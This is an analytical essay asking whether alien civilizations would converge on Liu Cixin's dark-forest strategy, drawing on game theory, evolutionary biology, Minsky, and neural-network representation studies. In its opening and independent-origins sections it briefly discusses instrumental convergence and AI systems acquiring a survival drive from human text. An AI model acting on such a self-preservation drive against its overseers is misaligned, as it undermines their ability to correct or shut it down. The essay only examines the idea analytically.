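# Do all intelligent species end up behaving alike? Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy and the idea of universal survival drives

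## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

In Liu Cixin's Three-Body trilogy, a series of Chinese science fiction novels, species that share no ancestor, biology or culture independently adopt the same policy towards strangers. Each keeps its own position secret and destroys any other civilization whose position it learns. Liu calls a universe full of such civilizations the dark forest, and his characters treat this policy as one that any intelligent species would come to follow, whatever the species was like at first.

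The story starts with contact between Earth and Trisolaris, a planet four light years away whose three suns repeatedly destroy what its inhabitants build. The Trisolarans want a stable home and send a fleet to take Earth. *The Three-Body Problem* first appeared in 2006, *The Dark Forest* in 2008, and *Death's End* in 2010. The argument about strangers is in *The Dark Forest*.

In *The Worst of All Possible Universes*, Liu (2014) describes science fiction as a literature of possibilities and his dark forest setting as the harshest possibility he could imagine. He does not offer it as a forecast, but he thinks the danger is worth taking seriously. When the Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer attributed the books' bleakness to Chinese history, Liu replied that the aliens in earlier Chinese science fiction had mostly been friends and mentors. He added that humanity's position looks more like that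 of Canada's indigenous peoples before the Europeans came than like that of Canada today.

Instrumental convergence is a related thesis from the theory of artificial intelligence. According to this thesis, some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve a very wide range of final goals, so agents who want quite different things would all have reason to pursue them. Liu assumes that a civilization needs above all to survive, whereas instrumental convergence is an attempt to derive that need from other goals. Liu's argument ends with a policy of hiding and striking, which does not follow from instrumental convergence alone.

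### What might converge

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. Conduct is what the agent does. "All intelligent species end up alike" could be a claim about any of these, and it can be true of one and false of the others.

Four people live along the same mountain road. One hermit wants to pray, and another wants to finish a catalogue of mosses. One trader is saving for a daughter's schooling, and another enjoys bargaining. All four take care to stay alive, because death would end their projects. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but a stranger walking up the road could predict almost nothing about their behavior from it. The hermits stay alive by bolting their doors, while the traders come out and show their goods because they would otherwise starve.

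Actors with different goals can also behave alike. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) describes the French government of 1799, which hoped only to keep what the Revolution had already won. It went on the offensive anyway, because it believed that only quick victories would break up the coalition against it. This defensive motive made no difference to France's neighbours, since a state that wanted conquest could have invaded them in the same way.

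Jervis illustrates the opposite case with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Both wanted to be safe. Britain was an island with stable politics and could safely wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and revolutionaries at home who might be encouraged by an uprising abroad, and if it waited until a threat was clear, it might be too late. So the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, and British leaders rejected the idea.

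Even agents with the same final goal can have different instrumental goals. Suppose a doctor and an infected traveller both care more than anything about a village surviving an epidemic. The doctor has reason to protect her own life and collect medicines, while the traveller has reason to leave for the hills, taking nothing.

So even if every intelligent species wants to survive, it does not follow that every one attacks strangers. That conclusion requires further premises about the situation, mainly about what strangers can do and how much warning they give.

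### Selection, reasoning and independent origins

Separate agents might come to behave alike in two ways. One is selection, in which agents that behave otherwise die out or lose to competitors, and the ones left over resemble each other. This can happen without anyone understanding why the behaviour works. But selection requires that agents differ at the start, that they keep their habits long enough to affect which of them survive, and that many fail.

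The other route is reasoning, in which agents facing the same situation work out the same answer. This can happen the first time they face it, with no casualties. The agents must calculate well and see their situation in the same way, and the situation must have only one right answer. That last requirement is easy to overlook, and some of the simplest models of conflict don't meet it.

The routes also lead to different predictions. If selection alone caused the similarity, young civilizations would behave in varied ways and only old ones would behave alike. If reasoning causes it, even a civilization that has never met another should already be cautious.

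Similarity counts as convergence only when it arises independently. If two species or cultures arrive at the same behavior separately, that is some evidence that the problem they faced favors it. But species with a common ancestor may have inherited the behavior, and cultures in contact may have copied it. Their similarity may then amount to a single case, which might not be typical.

All of the trilogy's civilizations have the same author, so their agreement is not evidence about real species, and only the reasoning Liu gives them can be tested. His comparison with Canada has a milder form of the same problem. Europeans and indigenous Canadians had been apart for a very long time, but they were one species, which may explain what they had in common. The problem also arises with AI systems trained on human writing, since a system could pick up a concern for survival from the text without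 any reasoning of its own.

### Fear between strangers

The idea that strangers might fight without wanting anything from each other is much older than science fiction. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered how people would live with no common power over them. He assumed that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Given this, he found three causes of quarrel. People attack for gain (competition), for safety ("diffidence", meaning distrust) and for reputation (glory). Distrust matters most for the dark forest, because it can make people attack even when they don't want their neighbours' goods or good opinion.

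Hobbes used both routes, reasoning and selection, within a few lines. He held that there is "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation", meaning that a prudent person subdues others before they become dangerous. He also observed that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and that neighbours who would happily stay within modest bounds cannot last long against them by defence alone. The two routes reinforce each other, since a modest person who foresees this has a reason to start expanding now. But the argument rests on two factual assumptions, that some people are conquerors and that defence eventually fails against them.

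Hobbes also noticed that the same lack of a common power has milder effects between kings. They keep their forts, guns and spies trained on one another like gladiators, while their subjects go on working and trading. Jervis explains this partly by the fact that states are much harder to destroy than people. Anyone who can survive a first attack can risk waiting to see what the other side does.

Distrust can do its damage even when nobody is a conqueror. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on up. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and gave it numbers.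 The payoffs to one side are these, and the other side faces the same ones:

| | Other side holds back | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Strike** | 0.5 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has two, one where both sides hold back and one where both strike. Holding back is better if the other side holds back (1 against 0.5), and striking is better if the other side strikes (0 against −0.5). Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing, so each stays only if he trusts the others to stay. Holding back together is better for everyone, but striking may be safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

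To find out which action is safer, suppose the other side is equally likely to strike or hold back. Holding back is then worth half of 1 plus half of −0.5, or 0.25. Striking is worth half of 0.5 plus half of 0, which is also 0.25, so the two actions tie. If the attacker instead gains 0.8 from a successful surprise and the victim loses 0.8, holding back is worth 0.1 and striking 0.4. The equilibrium in which both sides strike is then risk-dominant, meaning that its action is the better reply to even odds. If the gain and loss are 0.2, holding back is worth 0.4 and striking 0.1, so the equilibrium in which both sides hold back is risk-dominant.

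In general, if the attacker gains *h* from a successful surprise and the victim loses *h*, striking is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side will strike is greater than 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.8, any chance above one in five is enough. Once *h* is greater than 1, a successful surprise is worth more than peace, and striking is better whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides strike although both would have preferred peace.

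If *h* is below 1, two players with identical goals and perfect logic can settle on either peace or war, and the payoffs alone do not determine which. Anyone who expects all civilizations to reason their way to a first strike therefore has to show either that *h* is above 1 or that something pushes cautious players towards the worse equilibrium.

Schelling examined whether the regress of "he thinks I think" pushes two sides into attacking each other. He supposed that each side has some known chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or error. With a 20 per cent chance on each side and the payoffs in the table, each player can expect 0.64 if both decide to hold back, and would get only 0.4 by switching to a strike, so both hold back. With 80 per cent on each side, holding back yields 0.04 and striking 0.1, so both strike. If only one side is that unreliable, the other strikes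 in self-defence, and the unreliable side, expecting this, strikes too. So provided that both sides know the odds, either those odds are bad enough to start a war by themselves or the further layers of suspicion are harmless.

Fear can still build up in other ways. If the householder's finger tightens on the trigger as he gets more frightened, the burglar sees it and becomes more frightened too, so the chance of a shot rises on both sides without either man deciding to shoot. Schelling found that something similar can happen between calm, calculating players through their warning systems. A system set to miss fewer real attacks will produce more false alarms, and a false alarm can lead a side to launch a real attack. A side that feels more threatened will usually make its system more sensitive, and so become more dangerous to the other side, which then has reason to do the same.

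### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The size of *h* depends largely on weapons and geography. Jervis explained why in his work on the security dilemma, the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a window protect a household without threatening its neighbours. But Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, and any navy that size could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their colonies, so it was a threat to them even if Britain didn't intend it to be.

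The security dilemma is severe in some conditions and nearly disappears in others. Attack has the advantage, in Jervis's sense, when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separated this into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar the other side spends on attack, which mostly governs arms races. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which governs how likely a crisis is to end in war. Where defence has the advantage, neighbouring states that fear attack can all strengthen their defences without frightening each other. But states that only want to keep what they have must behave like aggressors when attack has the advantage. The dilemma is also less severe if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can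 then arm without being mistaken for a conqueror.

Decision makers act on their beliefs about all this, which can be wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to be short and to favour whoever moved first, and they hurried to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

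Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, showed that a very small doubt on this point can prevent cooperation. In their model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence has it, and each gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of which it is. A country whose reading clearly favours attack will refuse to cooperate. If a country's reading is slightly more favourable to defence, and errors are equally likely in both directions, there is an even chance that the other country's reading is less favourable than its own and that the other will therefore refuse. If refusing is the better choice at those odds (that is, risk-dominant), it refuses too. The same argument then applies to each slightly more favourable reading in turn. In the only equilibrium, neither country ever cooperates, even when both are certain that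 defence has the advantage and each is certain that the other is certain.

This result differs from Schelling's, in which suspicion adds nothing to the basic odds, because the assumptions differ. Schelling's players both know the odds and know that they both know them, while Acharya and Ramsay's countries never have that common knowledge. Acharya and Ramsay's result needs a starting point, a possible reading at which attack would plainly have the advantage. Each country must also think it likely enough that the other's reading is lower than its own. When errors are symmetrical, this second condition amounts to risk dominance, but with other patterns of error, cooperation can collapse without risk dominance. In many of the cases they studied, letting the two countries talk beforehand did not restore cooperation.

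## Before the trilogy: do separate minds end up alike? (1973 to 2003)

The countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model calculate what to do. Animals mostly don't, but the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) that game theory applies to them too. Selection takes the place of calculation, since animals that inherit a good way of fighting leave more offspring. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith recalled that this seemed unexpected at first, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had devised game theory to analyse conflicts between people.

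Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals with dangerous horns and teeth often settle disputes by roaring and shoving. Many biologists had supposed that this restraint evolved because it was good for the species. In their model, selection acted only on individuals, and animals still did best by fighting within limits and escalating only against an opponent that escalated.

### One pressure, several strategies

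Biologists usually teach the idea with a simpler game. Two animals want the same food, worth 4 units of reproductive success. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury loses it 10 units. A dove makes threats but runs away if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10, an average of −3. When two doves meet, each gets the food half the time, an average of 2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0.

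| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk then averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 7*p*, and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. If the share of hawks drops to 0.3, hawks average 1.9 and doves 1.4, so hawks become more common. If it rises to 0.5, hawks average 0.5 and doves 1, so hawks become rarer. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, where everyone averages 1.2. They would all get 2 if they were all doves, but a hawk that appeared among them would average nearly 4, so hawks would spread.

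These animals want the same food and face the same dangers, but no single behavior takes over. The stable result can be a population in which four animals in ten always fight, or one in which every animal fights four times in ten. Someone who knew the survival pressure exactly could predict the proportions, but not what the next animal will do.

The stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, as long as the prize is smaller than the harm. If the prize is worth 12 and an injury still subtracts 10, two hawks average 1 each, which is better than the nothing a dove gets from a hawk. Hawks then take over completely, although two doves would have had 6 each. Anyone who expects universal aggression between civilizations has to argue that the prize is greater than the harm for them too. Civilizations would also have to multiply and die out in large numbers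 before selection could produce either a stable mix or a takeover by hawks.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no mutant can improve on once the whole population has adopted it. They concluded that contests between identical opponents will probably lead to a mixture of strategies, as in the example above. But contestants are rarely identical. Usually one reached the disputed resource first, and animals can use that difference to settle the contest without a fight.

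If all members of a population fight when they arrived first and give way when they arrived second, they never injure each other. With the original numbers, they average 2 if each is first half the time. A hawk among them gets 4 when it is first but has to fight when it is second, so it averages only 0.5, and hawks can't spread. On these numbers, hawks also can't spread under the opposite custom, in which the first to arrive gives way to the second. Two populations could therefore settle the same problem peacefully by opposite rules.

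### Axelrod's tournaments

Hawks and doves don't remember whom they have met. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied players that do. He invited game theorists to send in computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against each other, using the history of the game to choose each move. The usual scoring gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

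Axelrod received fourteen entries and added a program that moved at random. Each game had 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest program, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which tit for tat also won. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), the second tournament had 62 entrants, who competed with full knowledge of the first.

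*Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) lists the qualities that people came to credit for tit for tat's success: it is never the first to defect, it punishes defection, it forgives, and its behaviour is easy to read. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out that programs of this type collect the highest total while "losing" most of their individual games. Against a program that always defects, tit for tat loses by 199 points to 204. But two tit-for-tat players score 600 each, while two defectors score 200 each. On these figures, tit for tat does better than constant defection as soon as about one meeting in 400 is with another tit-for-tat player.

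But tit for tat isn't the best strategy in every population. The best opening move against a program that always defects is to defect, but that move ruins the whole game against a program that cooperates until the first defection and then defects from then on. No program can open both ways, so none is best against both. In *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved the stronger result that if players expect to meet often enough, some combination of rival strategies can spread against any fixed strategy.

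Mistakes can also lower tit for tat's score. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the old programs and confirmed that tit for tat does very well in that field, where most of the top entries also reciprocate. When the researchers added random errors or widened the field to 209 strategies, several programs that had finished well down Axelrod's list rose substantially.

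So selection can favour cooperation between selfish players, but which strategies it favours depends on the strategies of the other players. The tournament results also depend on players meeting again and on the victim of a defection surviving to retaliate, which it can't do if a first strike destroys it.

### Would evolution repeat itself?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied the question to the whole history of life. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale in Canada, whose fossils are about 500 million years old and include animals with body plans unlike anything alive today. Gould argued that nobody looking at those animals at the time could have picked out the ones whose descendants would survive. One of the less impressive was *Pikaia*, a small swimming creature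 related to the ancestors of vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, apes or people. Gould thought that almost any replay would end without anything like human intelligence.

Simon Conway Morris did some of the Burgess Shale work that Gould admired, but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases in which separate lineages had evolved the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, though their common ancestor had no such eye. Conway Morris argued that only a few designs work well and that lineages keep evolving them. He expected something like human intelligence to appear wherever life develops far enough, although he suspected that suitable planets are so rare that we may be alone.

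Part of this disagreement is about how much detail to compare. Gould could accept that eyes will evolve again, and Conway Morris did not expect a second *Homo sapiens* with ten fingers. They differ over whether intelligence is more like an eye, which has evolved many times, or an elephant's trunk, which has evolved only once among living animals. A list of repeated designs can't settle this, because it leaves out everything that failed to repeat. It is better to start several populations in similar conditions and count how many evolve the same trait.

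The microbiologist Richard Lenski has done this with bacteria. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and put them in identical flasks with a little glucose. Every day he or a colleague moved one per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grew for between six and seven generations, and they regularly froze samples. The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. The cells of all twelve got bigger, and by 50,000 generations the populations grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor on average.

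But the flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability to use it, and then one did. For *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed bacteria from different points in that population's past and let them evolve again. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations did produce some. An earlier mutation seems to have made the ability much more likely to evolve, and the other populations had not had that mutation.

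The rarity depended partly on how the researchers ran the experiment, which weakens what looks like good evidence for Gould. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) selected directly for citrate use by giving bacteria long periods in which citrate was nearly the only food left. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, they reported 46 independent citrate eaters, some after only a dozen generations. An innovation depends less on a population's history, and becomes much more predictable, when it brings a strong and steady benefit.

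Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied a natural experiment with larger animals in *Contingency and Determinism in Replicated Adaptive Radiations of Island Lizards* (1998). The anole lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico come in recognisable types, such as a long-legged type that runs near the ground and a very short-legged type that creeps along twigs. Four types live on all four islands and two more on some of them. The researchers measured the lizards' bodies and used DNA to work out how they were related. Lizards of the same type on different islands were generally not close relatives, so the types had mostly arisen separately on each island rather than evolving once and spreading.

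This evidence favours Conway Morris, but the populations did not start out fully independent. Lenski's bacteria all descend from one cell, and Losos's lizards were already anoles, with the same toe pads and much the same genes. Species from different planets would not begin with so much in common.

### Abilities and motives

Intelligence offers a harder test, because clever animals appear on very distant branches of the tree of life. The ancestors of ravens and apes separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Physical and Social Cognitive Skills* (2020), Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens tasks designed for primates and compared their scores with those of 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. At four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult apes at judging quantities, understanding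 causes and reading social signals. They did worse at keeping track of objects in space. Eight birds raised by people are a small sample, but several other experiments support the same conclusion.

One of those bears on suspicion. Ravens hide food and steal each other's stores. In *Ravens Attribute Visual Access to Unseen Competitors*, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner (2016) first let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, each bird hid food while a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. The bird guarded its stores as if a rival were watching when the peephole was open, even though it couldn't see one, but not when the peephole was closed. Apes also keep track of what rivals can see, so something like the first step in the regress of "he thinks I think" has probably evolved more than once.

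Octopuses are more distant still. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small worm that lived well over 500 million years ago. For a 2024 study, *Multidimensional Social Influence Drives Leadership and Composition-Dependent Success in Octopus–Fish Hunting Groups*, Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues filmed 13 groups of octopuses and fish hunting together in the Red Sea. The fish scouted for prey, while the octopus largely decided when the group moved and sometimes punched fish that didn't contribute. Biologists often suggest that apes and ravens became intelligent because they have long lives and complicated social ties. Most octopuses otherwise live alone, and they die within a year or two, so they must have become intelligent by another route.

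These are similarities of ability, but the octopus also shows how far motives can differ. In most octopus species, the female lays eggs once, stops eating, guards the eggs until they hatch and then dies. In experiments reported in *Hormonal Inhibition of Feeding and Death in Octopus* (1977), Jerome Wodinsky removed two small glands near the eyes of brooding females. The females abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived considerably longer. So a mother octopus is able to go on living, but her hormones suppress the feeding that would keep her alive. Selection favors an animal's survival only as long as it helps produce descendants.

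Ravens, apes and octopuses all look after themselves most of the time, as one would expect if survival is useful for nearly everything an animal does. But a shared skill at solving problems doesn't imply that two species will care about the same things or treat strangers the same way.

### Minsky's argument that aliens will think like us

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that we could probably talk with aliens because they would think in ways similar to ours. He admitted that his arguments were weak, and he began with the large assumption that the aliens would want to cooperate.

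Minsky called his first argument "economics". Every thinking creature has limited space, time and materials. It needs the idea of a thing to manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal to manage time. A mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole could learn nothing from experience, because 50 features can be combined in about a quadrillion ways and it would never see the same scene twice. So a mind has to break the world into objects and causes, and hard problems into easier ones. He thought any intelligent alien would also need self-awareness, so that it could provide for its own welfare.

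The other argument, "sparseness", is more original. Some ideas have no close variants, because anything that resembles them turns out to be either the same idea or something vastly more complicated. Minsky's example is arithmetic. If you leave out the number 4, so that two and two make 5, then 5 has to be an even number, and so do 7 and 9, and by the time everything works again you have only renamed the numbers. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal zero and 4 plus 5 makes 3, which is useless for counting. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and every version failed.

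His explanation is that a short list of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are very few short lists. A small change in the consequences therefore usually can't come from a small change in the rules. Evolution and invention start with simple things, so they repeatedly arrive at the same few simple ideas.

Minsky had tested this in a small way with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote out the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a list of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, then one longer again, which is a primitive form of counting. Minsky concluded that a growing mind is bound to come across this kind of counting long before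 any alternative.

The experiment is suggestive, but what counts as simple depends on the language the rules are written in. Turing modeled his machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper, which may be why counting comes early in that language. Minsky also cites AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that rediscovered a good deal of arithmetic by searching for interesting ideas. Lenat had doubts about what this proved. *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), which he wrote with John Seely Brown, attributes much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a program often happen to produce meaningful mathematics.

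Minsky set two limits on the argument. He thought sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, because those come in all sorts of variations, and that it may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival, communication and expanding their control over the physical world. He allowed that beings far past that stage might care about things we cannot sympathise with. So he assumed that the minds he was discussing were concerned with survival, and didn't derive it. He expected aliens to share with us mostly a set of tools (number, cause, goal and trade), all of which an alien could use to plan an attack.

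### Do neural networks come to see the same world?

In 1985 nobody could compare many artificial minds, but researchers can now do something like this with neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of reality, an idea that closely resembles sparseness. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as pictures and sentences would be different shadows of one world.

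A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space. Huh and colleagues compared these spaces by checking whether they put matching items close together. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten pictures that a vision model placed closest to the picture and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the caption, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. With 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also resembled each other more.

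Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, which is close to Minsky's point. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that the best overlap between vision and language was 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and they left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

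In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that bigger networks can look more alike by accident. Bigger networks use more numbers for each item, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and they give researchers more layers to search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures to measure the scores that chance alone would produce, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of the overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of neighbours.

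*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned even the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model may agree on the closest match to a car because there are few other cars. With more pictures, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose, while the language model can pick a caption naming the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still above chance, but pairs of vision models, or of language models, kept scores of 0.35 or more in the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text held up when the researchers compared the nearest one per cent of the collection, which amounts to agreeing about broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point.

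Koepke and colleagues prefer a comparison with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives its surroundings through warmth and a bat through echoes, and such worlds may overlap only partly.

Some of the later work is less negative. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated which items a model links together from how far apart it puts them, two questions that earlier comparisons had mixed up. They joined all the items in each space into a single tree, using the shortest links available, and checked whether different models linked the same pairs. Agreement on the links rose with the models' ability, across the whole collection as well as among close neighbours. Agreement was weaker the more exactly the distances also had to match. *Platonic Representations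 under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that any one caption is a noisy description of its scene, which lowers the measured agreement. Correcting for this changes which models look most alike.

These results support Minsky fairly well on broad categories, and he had predicted that agreement would fail for complicated things. But the networks are a poor stand-in for aliens, because their agreement may come partly from us. People wrote the captions and chose the photographs, mostly from the same internet, and Huh and colleagues note that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human thinking. The agreement also concerns only how the networks represent the world, and minds that represent it alike can still have different goals, as two chess players do when they look at the same position.

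### *The Killing Star*

The American writers Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski reasoned directly from what aliens must be like to what they will do. In their novel *The Killing Star* (1995), a peaceful and prosperous humanity has just learned to build ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. Then missiles moving almost as fast hit the Earth and kill nearly everyone. An alien later tells two captives that humans became too dangerous as neighbours once they could reach such speeds.

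The reasoning rests on three rules that Pellegrino had already used in his novel *Flying to Valhalla* (1993). The review *Flying to Valhalla, Charles Pellegrino* lists them: the aliens' survival will matter more to them than our survival does, wimps don't become top dogs, and the aliens will assume that the first two rules apply to us.

The first rule, about motives, is the easiest to accept, but "their survival" treats a species as a unit. Selection acts mainly on individuals, as Maynard Smith and Price insisted, and individuals of one species compete with each other and sometimes die for their young. A species acts as a unit only if its members have some way of deciding together. Even then, a species that puts itself first could behave like tit for tat, which never defects first.

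The second rule relies on the argument that selection favors ruthlessness, so any species that dominates its planet must be ruthless. The hawk–dove game shows why this doesn't follow. When fights cause serious harm, being a dove becomes more advantageous as hawks become more common. A species could also have become dominant because its members cooperated unusually well. Even then, we wouldn't know how it would treat outsiders, since the rivals it overcame at home were nothing like a civilization in another star system.

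The third rule is about beliefs, and it can do harm even if the other two are false. In Schelling's game, two peaceful sides will both strike if each believes the other is ruthless. The weapon makes this worse because a missile at nearly the speed of light arrives just behind the light that would reveal it. The victim gets almost no warning, and one hit can wreck a planet. Jervis's states could wait because they would survive a first strike. Pellegrino and Zebrowski's aliens believe they would not survive one, but their own first strike leaves survivors scattered around the solar system. One group of survivors eventually makes the Sun explode to kill the invaders.

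## Liu Cixin's argument and how his civilizations behave (2006 to 2010)

The aliens in *The Killing Star* attack because they have seen what human ships can do, but Liu's civilizations attack strangers even when they know nothing about them except their position. An argument for doing this has to hold for every possible kind of stranger, and one of Liu's characters derives it from axioms, as in geometry.

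The axioms come from Ye Wenjie, the Chinese astrophysicist whose radio message first alerted Trisolaris to humanity. Years later she runs into Luo Ji, a former astronomer who teaches sociology without much ambition, and suggests that he take up cosmic sociology. In *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu, 2015), she gives him two axioms: "Survival is the primary need of civilization" and "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She tells him that he will also need the ideas of the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either.

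Ye expects the theory to be simple because the stars are so far away. Each star looks like a point from Earth, and she thinks distance filters out the chaos in the societies there, so Luo Ji can treat civilizations as points too. This is a large assumption, because distance only hides the differences between civilizations from an observer. Those differences may still affect what each civilization does when it finds a neighbour.

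### From two axioms to a first strike

In the English translation of the whole novel, Liu's *The Dark Forest* (2015), Luo Ji compares his task with Darwin's. Darwin started from the variety of living things and looked for a rule behind it. Luo Ji already has the rules and must work out what sort of universe they would produce. He also has a puzzle to start from, which is that the galaxy looks like an empty desert and yet the nearest star has an advanced civilization. Much later he explains his solution to Shi Qiang, the policeman who looks after him. It goes roughly like this:

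1. Civilizations need above all to survive. Luo Ji assumes this.
2. Civilizations keep growing, while the supply of matter stays the same. He assumes this too, along with Ye's supposition that there are about as many civilizations as visible stars.
3. A civilization that discovers another can't tell whether it is benevolent, by which Luo Ji means only that it doesn't attack first. Even if both are benevolent, neither knows what the other thinks of it, or what the other thinks it thinks. This is the chain of suspicion, and Luo Ji argues for it. People on Earth belong to one species, share an ecosystem and much of their culture, and live close together, so they can talk and settle their doubts after a level or two. Between the stars, a war could be over before talking had settled anything.
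4. A weak civilization may not stay weak. Luo Ji argues for this technological explosion from a single example. Life on Earth is billions of years old, but humans developed modern technology in about three hundred years. A civilization that looks primitive when its neighbours discover it could have overtaken them by the time their ships arrive.
5. It is therefore dangerous to contact a stranger, because a message reveals where the sender is. Ignoring the stranger is also dangerous, because it may grow and find you later. Luo Ji infers this from steps 3 and 4.
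6. So a civilization should hide. This follows if at least one of those who might notice it would attack.
7. It should also destroy anyone it finds. Luo Ji argues by elimination, since he has rejected both contact and silence. He assumes that an attack is cheap and certain to work, and that nobody will trace it back to the attacker.

The result is the dark forest, where every civilization is an armed hunter trying not to make a sound. A hunter who meets anyone else, even a baby or an old man, can only open fire. Luo Ji thinks this is also why humans had never found any aliens.

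Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, adds to step 4 that if two civilizations can exchange messages, both have reached a level of technology at which one could threaten the other.

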